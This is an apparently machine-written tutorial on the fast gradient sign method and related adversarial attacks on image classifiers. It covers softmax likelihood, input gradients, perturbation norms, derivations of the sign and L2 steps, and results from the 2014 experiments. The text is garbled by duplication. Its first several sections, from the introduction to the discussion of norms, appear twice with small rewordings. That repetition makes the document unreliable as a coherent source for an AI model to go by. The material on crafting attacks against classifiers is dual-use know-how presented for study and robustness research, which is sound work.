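# The fast gradient sign method and its descendants: adversarial perturbations that lower the likelihood of the correct class

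## Classifiers, likelihood and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial example" for the changed input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, because a person can slightly alter every pixel of a photograph and it will still look the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which finds a perturbation with a single gradient computation. It moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever makes the correct class less likely. Later attacks repeat the step, optimize a different quantity or apply the resulting perturbation to another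 model. Researchers also use these perturbations to train and test models. To understand these methods, a reader needs some idea of what a classifier computes and how people measure the size of a change.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels gives hw numbers; a colour image gives three times as many, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test set, is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers.

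The network passes this list through a series of layers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a simple case in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. An MNIST classifier has ten logits, and a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has a thousand.

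Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_m))

Here z_i is the logit of class i and m is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 (cat), 2 (dog) and 1 (fox). The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

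The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The most important difference is the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. The classifier makes a mistake when the margin is negative. For the cat, the margin is 4 − 2 = 2.

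The outputs of a softmax network can be treated as probabilities, rather than just scores that sum to one, because of how the network is trained. As Szegedy and colleagues note, a softmax network trained with the cross-entropy loss represents a conditional distribution of the label given the input. In this literature, the "likelihood of the correct class" is the softmax output for that class, p(y | x), where x is the input and y its correct label. This likelihood is the model's own estimate and can be badly wrong.

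### The loss, and why raising it lowers the likelihood

The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the logarithm of that probability:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

For the cat above, the loss is −log 0.844, or about 0.17 with natural logarithms. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6. The loss is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on the right answer, and it has no upper limit.

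The loss is −log p, where p is the likelihood of the correct class, so it rises whenever p falls. Maximising the loss is therefore the same as minimising p. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p. This factor is negative and the same for every pixel, so the two gradients point in opposite directions and otherwise differ only in length. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it produces the same perturbation whether it is set up to raise the loss or to lower p.

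The likelihood of the correct class does not always determine which class the classifier chooses. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and two images both show cats. If the classifier assigns the first image 0.40 for cat and 0.30 each for dog and fox, it correctly chooses cat. If it assigns the second image 0.45 for cat and 0.50 for dog, it wrongly chooses dog, even though the second image has the lower loss.

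### The input gradient

Training a model and attacking it both use the loss function J(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's weights and biases, x is the image and y is its correct label. In training, the developer holds the image fixed, computes how J changes with each parameter in θ, and adjusts the parameters to lower J. An attacker instead keeps θ fixed and changes the pixels to raise J, using the derivatives of J with respect to each pixel, which together are called the input gradient. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of the field, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe such attacks as "undoing training", a fair summary, although the attack leaves the model unchanged.

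A classifier with a single layer shows how closely the two gradients are related. Its logit for class k is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight W_ki on pixel i, plus a constant. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus one if the class is the correct one. For the cat photograph these error terms are −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. From there:

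- the derivative with respect to the weight W_ki is the error term of class k times the value of pixel i;
- the derivative with respect to pixel i is the sum, over all the classes, of each error term times the weight W_ki.

A pixel of brightness 0.6 might have weights of 0.5 for cat, −1 for dog and 2 for fox. The derivative of the loss with respect to its cat weight is −0.156 × 0.6, or about −0.094, so a training step would increase that weight. The derivative with respect to the pixel itself is −0.078 − 0.114 + 0.084, or about −0.108. Brightening the pixel would lower the loss, so an attacker darkens it. Darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss by only about 0.001, but an image has many pixels and the attacker can change all of them at once.

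In a network with many layers, the backpropagation algorithm computes derivatives by working backwards from the loss, one layer at a time. To reach the weights of an early layer, it must first find the derivatives with respect to the inputs of every later layer. The input of the first layer is the image. Training doesn't need the derivative with respect to the image, because it adjusts the weights and leaves the image fixed, but computing it takes only one more step of the same backward pass. An input gradient therefore takes roughly as much computation as one image does in one round of training.

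The gradient is a local slope, so it gives the effect of a very small change to the current image. Experiments are needed to find out how well it predicts the effect of a larger change.

### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. So researchers set a budget, usually written ε (epsilon), and require the perturbation to be no larger than that. "Larger" needs a definition, and Carlini and Wagner list the ones in common use:

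- The **max norm**, or L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single value. It places no limit on how many values change.
- The **L2 norm** is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The **L0 norm** is the number of values that change, by however much. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels and not the separate colour values.

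Two perturbations of a four-pixel grey image, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), rank differently under them:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | Max norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0, 0, +0.40, 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A max-norm budget of 0.03 allows the faint change to every pixel but not the bright spot, and an L0 budget of one pixel does the opposite. The faint change also has the smaller L2 norm here, but the L2 norm of such a change grows with the number of pixels. A change of 0.03 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has an L2 norm of 0.84, about twice that of the bright spot. An L2 norm therefore means little without the image size. Some papers avoid this problem by reporting the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values.

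Perturbations also look different depending on which norm limits them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, associate limits on the L2 and max norms with a faint blurring of the whole picture. A limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, concentrates the changes in a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise. None of these norms measures what people notice. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large perturbation under all of them, but hardly anyone would spot it. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best and leave a good measure of perceptual similarity to future research.

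FGSM measures the size of a perturbation by the max norm, and Goodfellow and colleagues justified this choice by the precision of digital images. These often store each value in 8 bits, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest. They argued that a classifier should therefore not respond to a perturbation that is below this precision at every pixel. I see no flaw in this argument, but it covers only perturbations smaller than one step of the 8-bit scale, and most experiments allow larger ones.

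## Classifiers, likelihood and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for the changed input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, because slightly altering every pixel of a photograph can leave it looking the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which finds a perturbation with a single gradient computation. It moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the correct class less likely. Later attacks repeat this step, optimize a different quantity or use the perturbation against another model.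 Researchers also use these perturbations to train and test models.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels has hw numbers, and a colour picture has three times as many because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers.

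The network passes this list through a series of layers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a simple case in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. An MNIST classifier has ten logits, and a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has a thousand.

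Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_m))

Here z_i is the logit of class i and m is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 (cat), 2 (dog) and 1 (fox). The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

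The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The classifier makes a mistake when the margin is negative. For the cat, the margin is 4 − 2 = 2.

The training justifies treating these outputs as probabilities, and not just as scores that sum to one. Szegedy and colleagues note that a softmax network trained with the cross-entropy loss represents a conditional distribution of the label given the input. In this literature, the "likelihood of the correct class" is the softmax output for that class, p(y | x), where x is the input and y its correct label. This output is only the model's estimate and can be badly wrong.

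### The loss, and why raising it lowers the likelihood

The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the logarithm of that probability:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

For the cat above, the loss is −log 0.844, or about 0.17 with natural logarithms. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6. The loss is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on the right answer, and it has no upper limit.

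Since the logarithm increases with its argument, a change to the image raises the loss exactly when it lowers the probability p of the correct class, so maximising the loss is equivalent to minimising that class's likelihood. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p, a negative number that is the same for every pixel. The two gradients therefore point in exactly opposite directions, though their lengths can differ. A method that uses only the signs of the gradient, such as FGSM, produces the same perturbation whether it is set up to increase the loss or to decrease p.

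The likelihood of the correct class does not by itself determine the classifier's answer. With three classes, the classifier still labels an image of a cat correctly if it gives cat 0.40 and dog and fox 0.30 each, but it mislabels one if it gives cat 0.45 and dog 0.50. The mislabeled image has the lower loss because its probability for cat is higher.

### The input gradient

Training and attacking both use the loss J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the model's weights and biases. In training, the developer holds the image x fixed, computes how J changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower J. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how J changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise J. The list of derivatives with respect to the pixels is the input gradient. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes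 attacks that raise the training loss in this way as "undoing training", which is a fair description, although the attack leaves the model unchanged.

A classifier with a single layer shows how closely the two gradients are related. Its logit for class k is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight W_ki on pixel i, plus a constant. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus one if the class is the correct one. For the cat photograph these error terms are −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. From there:

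- the derivative with respect to the weight W_ki is the error term of class k times the value of pixel i;
- the derivative with respect to pixel i is the sum, over all the classes, of each error term times the weight W_ki.

For example, one pixel might have a brightness of 0.6 and weights of 0.5 for cat, −1 for dog and 2 for fox. The derivative of the loss with respect to its cat weight is −0.156 × 0.6, or about −0.094, so a training step would increase that weight. The derivative with respect to the pixel itself is −0.078 − 0.114 + 0.084, or about −0.108. Brightening the pixel would lower the loss, so an attacker darkens it. Darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss by only about 0.001, but an image has many pixels and the attacker can change all of them at once.

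Backpropagation computes derivatives one layer at a time, working backwards from the loss. To reach the weights of an early layer, it must first find the derivatives with respect to the inputs of every later layer. The input of the first layer is the image. Training doesn't need the derivative with respect to the image, because it adjusts only the weights, but computing that derivative takes just one more step of the same backward pass. An input gradient therefore takes roughly as much computation as processing one image in one round of training.

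The gradient is a local slope, so it gives the effect of a very small change to the current image. How far an attacker can rely on it for a larger change has to be tested by experiment.

### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. So researchers set a budget, usually written ε (epsilon), and require the perturbation to be no larger than that. "Larger" needs a definition, and Carlini and Wagner list the ones in common use:

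- The max norm, or L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single value. It places no limit on how many values change.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L0 norm is the number of values that change, by however much. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels and not the separate colour values.

Here are two perturbations of a four-pixel grey image, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

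| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | Max norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0, 0, +0.40, 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A max-norm budget of 0.03 allows the faint change to every pixel and forbids the bright spot. An L0 budget of one pixel does the opposite. The faint change also seems smaller by the L2 norm here, but that norm grows with the number of pixels changed. A change of 0.03 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has an L2 norm of 0.84, about twice that of the bright spot, while its max norm is still 0.03. An L2 figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the image. To account for size, some papers report the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values.

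Perturbations limited by different norms also look different. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, associate L2 and max-norm budgets with a slight blurring of the whole picture. A budget on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, concentrates the changes in a few pixels and produces what looks like salt-and-pepper noise. None of these norms measures what people notice. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large perturbation under all of them, but hardly anyone would spot it. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best and leave the search for a good measure to future work.

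FGSM uses the max norm, which Goodfellow and colleagues justified by the limited precision of digital images. These images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation that stays below that precision at every pixel. The argument is sound, but it covers only budgets under one step of the 8-bit scale. For MNIST they used a budget of 0.25, or about 64 steps, and defended it on the grounds that the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after the change.

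Papers also state budgets on two scales. Some use the stored whole numbers from 0 to 255, and others divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. A few networks rescale their inputs again. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, with an ε of 0.007, which was one 8-bit step after that network's conversion. On the 0 to 1 scale, one step is about 0.004. Changed pixels must stay within the scale's range, so attack programs clip them. With a budget of 8, a pixel at 250 can rise only to 255.

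### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US standards institute NIST, defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It also describes a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are more realistic, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a model performs in the worst case. Biggio and Roli caution that even a "black-box" attacker knows what task the system performs and, for an image classifier, that the inputs are pixels, and so can guess what sort of data the developers trained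 it on.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one but not the other way round. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed by making the classifier label a Siberian husky as an Alaskan malamute, an error that Wiyatno and colleagues call relatively benign. Older security papers use "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular users or samples. Biggio and Roli keep that usage and call an attack meant to produce a chosen wrong class "error-specific".

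### The discovery of 2013

By 2004, researchers had shown that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past linear filters. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks.

Szegedy and colleagues made the same discovery while trying to interpret image-recognition networks. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli they had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. They produced pictures that looked like the originals but that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labelled "ostrich".

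Random noise lowers accuracy far less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with adversarial perturbations that had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 (an L2 norm of about 1.7). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%.

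They also found that the examples transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one network often fools another. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each, so that networks from different halves shared no training images. Test digits altered to fool a network from one half caused a modest 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design from the other half, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a root-mean-square change of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. These were small networks on an easy task.

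Szegedy and colleagues' method was slow. It used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that takes many gradient steps while keeping each pixel within its legal range. To balance the size of the perturbation against its effect, they had to repeat the whole optimisation with different settings for every image. They had already tried training on the perturbed images, with some success on MNIST, but Goodfellow and colleagues judged that the procedure took too much computation for extensive experiments.

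## The fast gradient sign method: one step that lowers the correct class's likelihood

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow L-BFGS search with a formula. The attacker computes the input gradient once, at the original image, and adds this perturbation to the image:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the input gradient, and the sign function turns each derivative into +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves by exactly ε. The method discards the size of each derivative because, under a max-norm budget, the attacker needs only its sign.

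### Deriving the sign step

Ideally, an attacker would find the perturbation δ that makes J(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible while keeping every change δ_i between −ε and ε. No formula solves this problem for a deep network. FGSM solves an easier problem, which replaces the loss by its first-order (straight-line) approximation around x:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

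Here g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value i, and n is the number of pixel values. The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum.

The max norm limits each δ_i without regard to the others, so the attacker can choose each one separately. If g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = ε, which adds εg_i to the sum. If g_i is negative, the best choice is δ_i = −ε, which adds ε|g_i|. If g_i is zero, the choice makes no difference. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, define sign(0) as 0 for this case, which leaves the pixel alone. Together these choices give δ = ε · sign(g), and the predicted rise in the loss is

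ε(|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient. Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, a university lecture, reaches the same answer through Hölder's inequality. By that inequality, the sum can never exceed the max norm of δ times the L1 norm of g, and the sign step attains this limit.

The loss is −log p, so a rise of ε‖g‖₁ multiplies the likelihood of the correct class by exp(−ε‖g‖₁). For a three-pixel image with gradient (0.9, −0.1, 0.02) and a budget of ε = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.102. If the likelihood started at 0.844, it would fall to about 0.76.

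The attacker could instead scale the gradient until its largest entry is 0.1, keeping its proportions. That perturbation is about (0.1, −0.011, 0.002), and it gains only 0.091 because it hardly changes the second and third pixels. The sign step's advantage is small here because one pixel dominates. In an image of 784 pixels with one derivative of 1 and 783 derivatives of 0.1, a budget of 0.01 gives a predicted gain of 0.79 for the sign step and 0.09 for the scaled gradient. The weak pixels together account for most of the possible gain, and the scaled gradient changes each of them by only a tenth of the budget, while the sign step uses the full budget on every pixel.

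The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the scaled gradient as "Fast Gradient L∞". This name can be confusing because FGSM has the same L-infinity budget and makes fuller use of it.

### The L2 version, and where the sign comes from

Now suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The attacker still maximises g_1δ_1 + … + g_nδ_n, but a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others, so the pixels no longer separate. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer: the sum is at most the length of g times the length of δ, and it reaches that limit only when the two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

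δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂. The loss and its linear approximation are the same as before, but the new budget removes the sign function from the step.

With an L1 budget, the attacker puts all of it into the pixel with the largest derivative. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022), which gives the solutions for all three norms, assumes that only one pixel has the largest derivative. If several tie, any split among them gives the same gain.

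For the three-pixel gradient and a budget of 0.1 in each norm, the results are:

| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.102 |
| L2 | (0.099, −0.011, 0.002) | 0.091 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.090 |

The gains shrink down the table because the same limit of 0.1 allows fewer perturbations in each successive norm. Any perturbation with an L1 norm of at most 0.1 also has an L2 norm of at most 0.1, and any perturbation within the L2 limit is also within the max-norm limit.

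Lyu and colleagues derived a single formula for every p-norm with p above 1, with the max-norm and L1 cases as limits:

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the normalised gradient. As p grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0 and the changes to different pixels approach the same size, so in the limit only the signs of the gradient matter. The predicted gain is ε‖g‖_q for every p. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for any norm, the largest first-order gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

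Changing the objective doesn't change the form of the step. Chan's objective, for example, is the score of a chosen class minus the highest other score, with no softmax or logarithm. Under a max-norm budget, the best first-order step is still ε times the sign of the objective's gradient.

The L2 step has several names. The 2018 survey lists it as "Fast Gradient L2", while *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) calls it the fast gradient method, or FGM, and treats it as a generalisation of FGSM. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses FGM for the whole family and keeps "sign" for the max-norm case. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) defines FGSM as the step that maximises the linear term over whatever perturbations the attacker is allowed, but notes that Goodfellow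 and colleagues developed it for the max norm.

The L2 and sign steps can produce very different-looking perturbations. Lyu and colleagues applied the L2 step to MNIST digits with a budget of 1, and at first glance the digits looked unchanged. When they magnified the perturbations tenfold, some digits changed shape. For example, a 2 lost its bottom right corner and became a 7, and a 3 became an 8. The L2 step keeps the relative sizes of the derivatives, so the pixels that matter most to the classifier stand out, whereas the sign step hides that pattern by changing every pixel by the same amount.

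### An objection to the sign

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, argue that the sign function sends attacks in the wrong direction. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest per unit of Euclidean length, and the sign vector usually points elsewhere. They give the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

The cosine is 1 only if all the derivatives have the same size. For the three-pixel gradient it is 0.65, an angle of about 49 degrees. The sign step (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has a Euclidean length of 0.173, and a step of that length along the gradient would gain 0.157 instead of 0.102.

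The first entry of that longer gradient step, (0.172, −0.019, 0.004), exceeds the budget of 0.1. Clipping it to 0.1 cuts the gain to 0.092, which is less than the sign step's gain. So the objection fails for a single step that uses the whole max-norm budget. It has more force against attacks that take many small steps, because the budget limits only their total change, and one step can change some pixels more than others without exceeding it. Cheng and colleagues designed their replacement mainly for those attacks.

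### The procedure

To attack an image x with correct label y, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run x through the model and compute the cross-entropy loss for label y.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the image, which gives one derivative per pixel value.
3. Replace each derivative by its sign.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.
5. Clip every value to the valid range, such as 0 to 1.
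6. Run the new image through the model and check whether the predicted class has changed.

Step 6 matters because the first five steps don't guarantee an error. For this reason, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) sometimes call the output a "candidate adversarial image". They also count a success mainly when the model classified the original image correctly, since otherwise they would credit the attack with a mistake the model was already making.

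The derivation still holds when pixel values are clipped. Clipping narrows the range of changes open to a pixel, but the best choice is still the end of that range in the direction of the gradient's sign. A black pixel with a negative derivative stays black, which doesn't affect how the other pixels should change. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) writes the L2 step with the same clipping to the range from 0 to 1. In an L2 attack, however, clipping wastes part of the budget, because the attacker could have used whatever is removed from one pixel to change another.

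The 2014 formula does not clip pixels to the valid range, and CleverHans, a widely used attack library, makes clipping optional (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). Clipping can matter a good deal on MNIST because most of its pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so clipping cancels most of the change wherever the gradient points out of the valid range. Two papers that both report "FGSM with ε = 0.25" may therefore have run attacks of different strength.

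For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class and moves against its gradient:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target))

The minus sign lowers the loss for the target and so raises its likelihood. With two classes this is the same as the untargeted step, because raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount. With more classes, the two steps can move a pixel in opposite directions. For example, the untargeted step darkens the earlier pixel in the cat photograph, which has weights of 0.5 for cat, −1 for dog and 2 for fox. If the target is "fox", the loss has a derivative of 0.844 × 0.5 − 0.114 − 0.958 × 2, or about −1.61, so subtracting its sign brightens the pixel. Darkening it would lower the likelihood of "cat" mostly by raising that of "dog".

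Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of the targeted step on random noise instead of photographs, to make a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, recognise a class of their choice. One gradient step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. It always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They expected the method to do worse with more classes, because a step towards one class can also raise another's likelihood.

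### Why small changes add up in a linear classifier

The simplest model to attack is logistic regression with two classes. It computes a single score, s = w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the classifier chooses that class when s is positive.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the image's score is +3, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. The score falls to −0.92, and the probability of the correct class falls to about 0.28.

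Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. Noise would have to shift the score by more than 21 standard deviations to change the answer. The attack shifts the score √784 = 28 times as far as typical noise does, and that factor grows with the number of pixels.

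The budget of 0.1 was more than the attacker needed. According to Chan, the smallest max-norm change that brings a linear classifier to its decision boundary is the score divided by the L1 norm of the weights. Here that is 3/39.2, or about 0.077.

For logistic regression the FGSM step is exactly optimal. Write the label y as +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The cross-entropy loss is then

J = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

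This loss rises whenever y(w·x + b) falls, so the attacker should make y(w·x + b) as small as possible. That quantity is linear in the pixels, and the argument used to derive FGSM therefore solves the problem without any approximation. The answer is δ = −εy · sign(w), which lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. FGSM gives the same perturbation, because the gradient of J is −y times w times a positive number. (Goodfellow and colleagues give the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), which holds for images labelled +1. For the other class it is +sign(w).)

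The step is exact even though the linear approximation behind it can be poor. In the 784-pixel example, the loss starts at 0.049 and the approximation predicts a rise of 0.19, but the actual rise is 1.21, more than six times as much, because the loss curve steepens as the score falls. This error doesn't weaken the attack, because the steepening scales every pixel's derivative by the same positive factor and leaves the signs unchanged.

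The same example shows the effect of leaving out the sign, as Papernot and colleagues do in their printed formula for FGSM, which adds ε times the raw gradient. In a confident classifier the raw gradient is tiny. Each derivative here has a size of about 0.0024, so with ε = 0.1 each pixel would move by 0.00024 and the score by 0.009 instead of 3.92. Without the sign, ε only scales the gradient and no longer limits how far each pixel can move. A more confident model would then seem harder to attack simply because its gradient is smaller.

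Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a logistic regression classifier using MNIST images of 3s and 7s. The classifier mislabelled 1.6% of the original images and 99% of them after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. Because the gradient's sign depends only on the weights and the label, every 3 received the same perturbation and every 7 received its negative. Displayed as an image, the perturbation shows the signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a person would not readily connect this image with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

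This exactness depends on having only two classes. With three or more, each pixel's derivative mixes the weights of several classes in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, which shift as the image changes. For the cat photograph, the pixel discussed above has a derivative of −0.108, so FGSM darkens it. If changes to other pixels brought the probabilities to 0.3 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.6 for fox, its derivative would be +0.75, and brightening it would raise the loss. FGSM would still darken the pixel because it computes the gradient only once, at the start. So even a one-layer classifier with ten classes may have a better perturbation than the one FGSM finds.

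### What the 2014 experiments found

The best-known FGSM example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to lecture slides from the University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). The attack used an ε of 0.007, which equals one 8-bit step on GoogLeNet's input scale but nearly 1.8 steps on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the example covers only one photograph, it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the attack with a picture of a robin, which VGG-19 recognised with 98.23% confidence but mislabelled after an FGSM step of 4/255.

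Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets. They attacked a one-layer softmax classifier and two maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Test set | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
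| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

When the MNIST maxout network made a mistake, it gave the wrong digit an average probability of 97.6%, so the correct digit's likelihood fell to at most 2.4% on average. The maxout network also resisted the attack slightly more often than the softmax classifier. This would be expected if a linear step works best on the model closest to linear, but a comparison of two models can't establish the cause.

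The two budgets in the table are on different scales. The MNIST pixels ranged from 0 to 1. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 was a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

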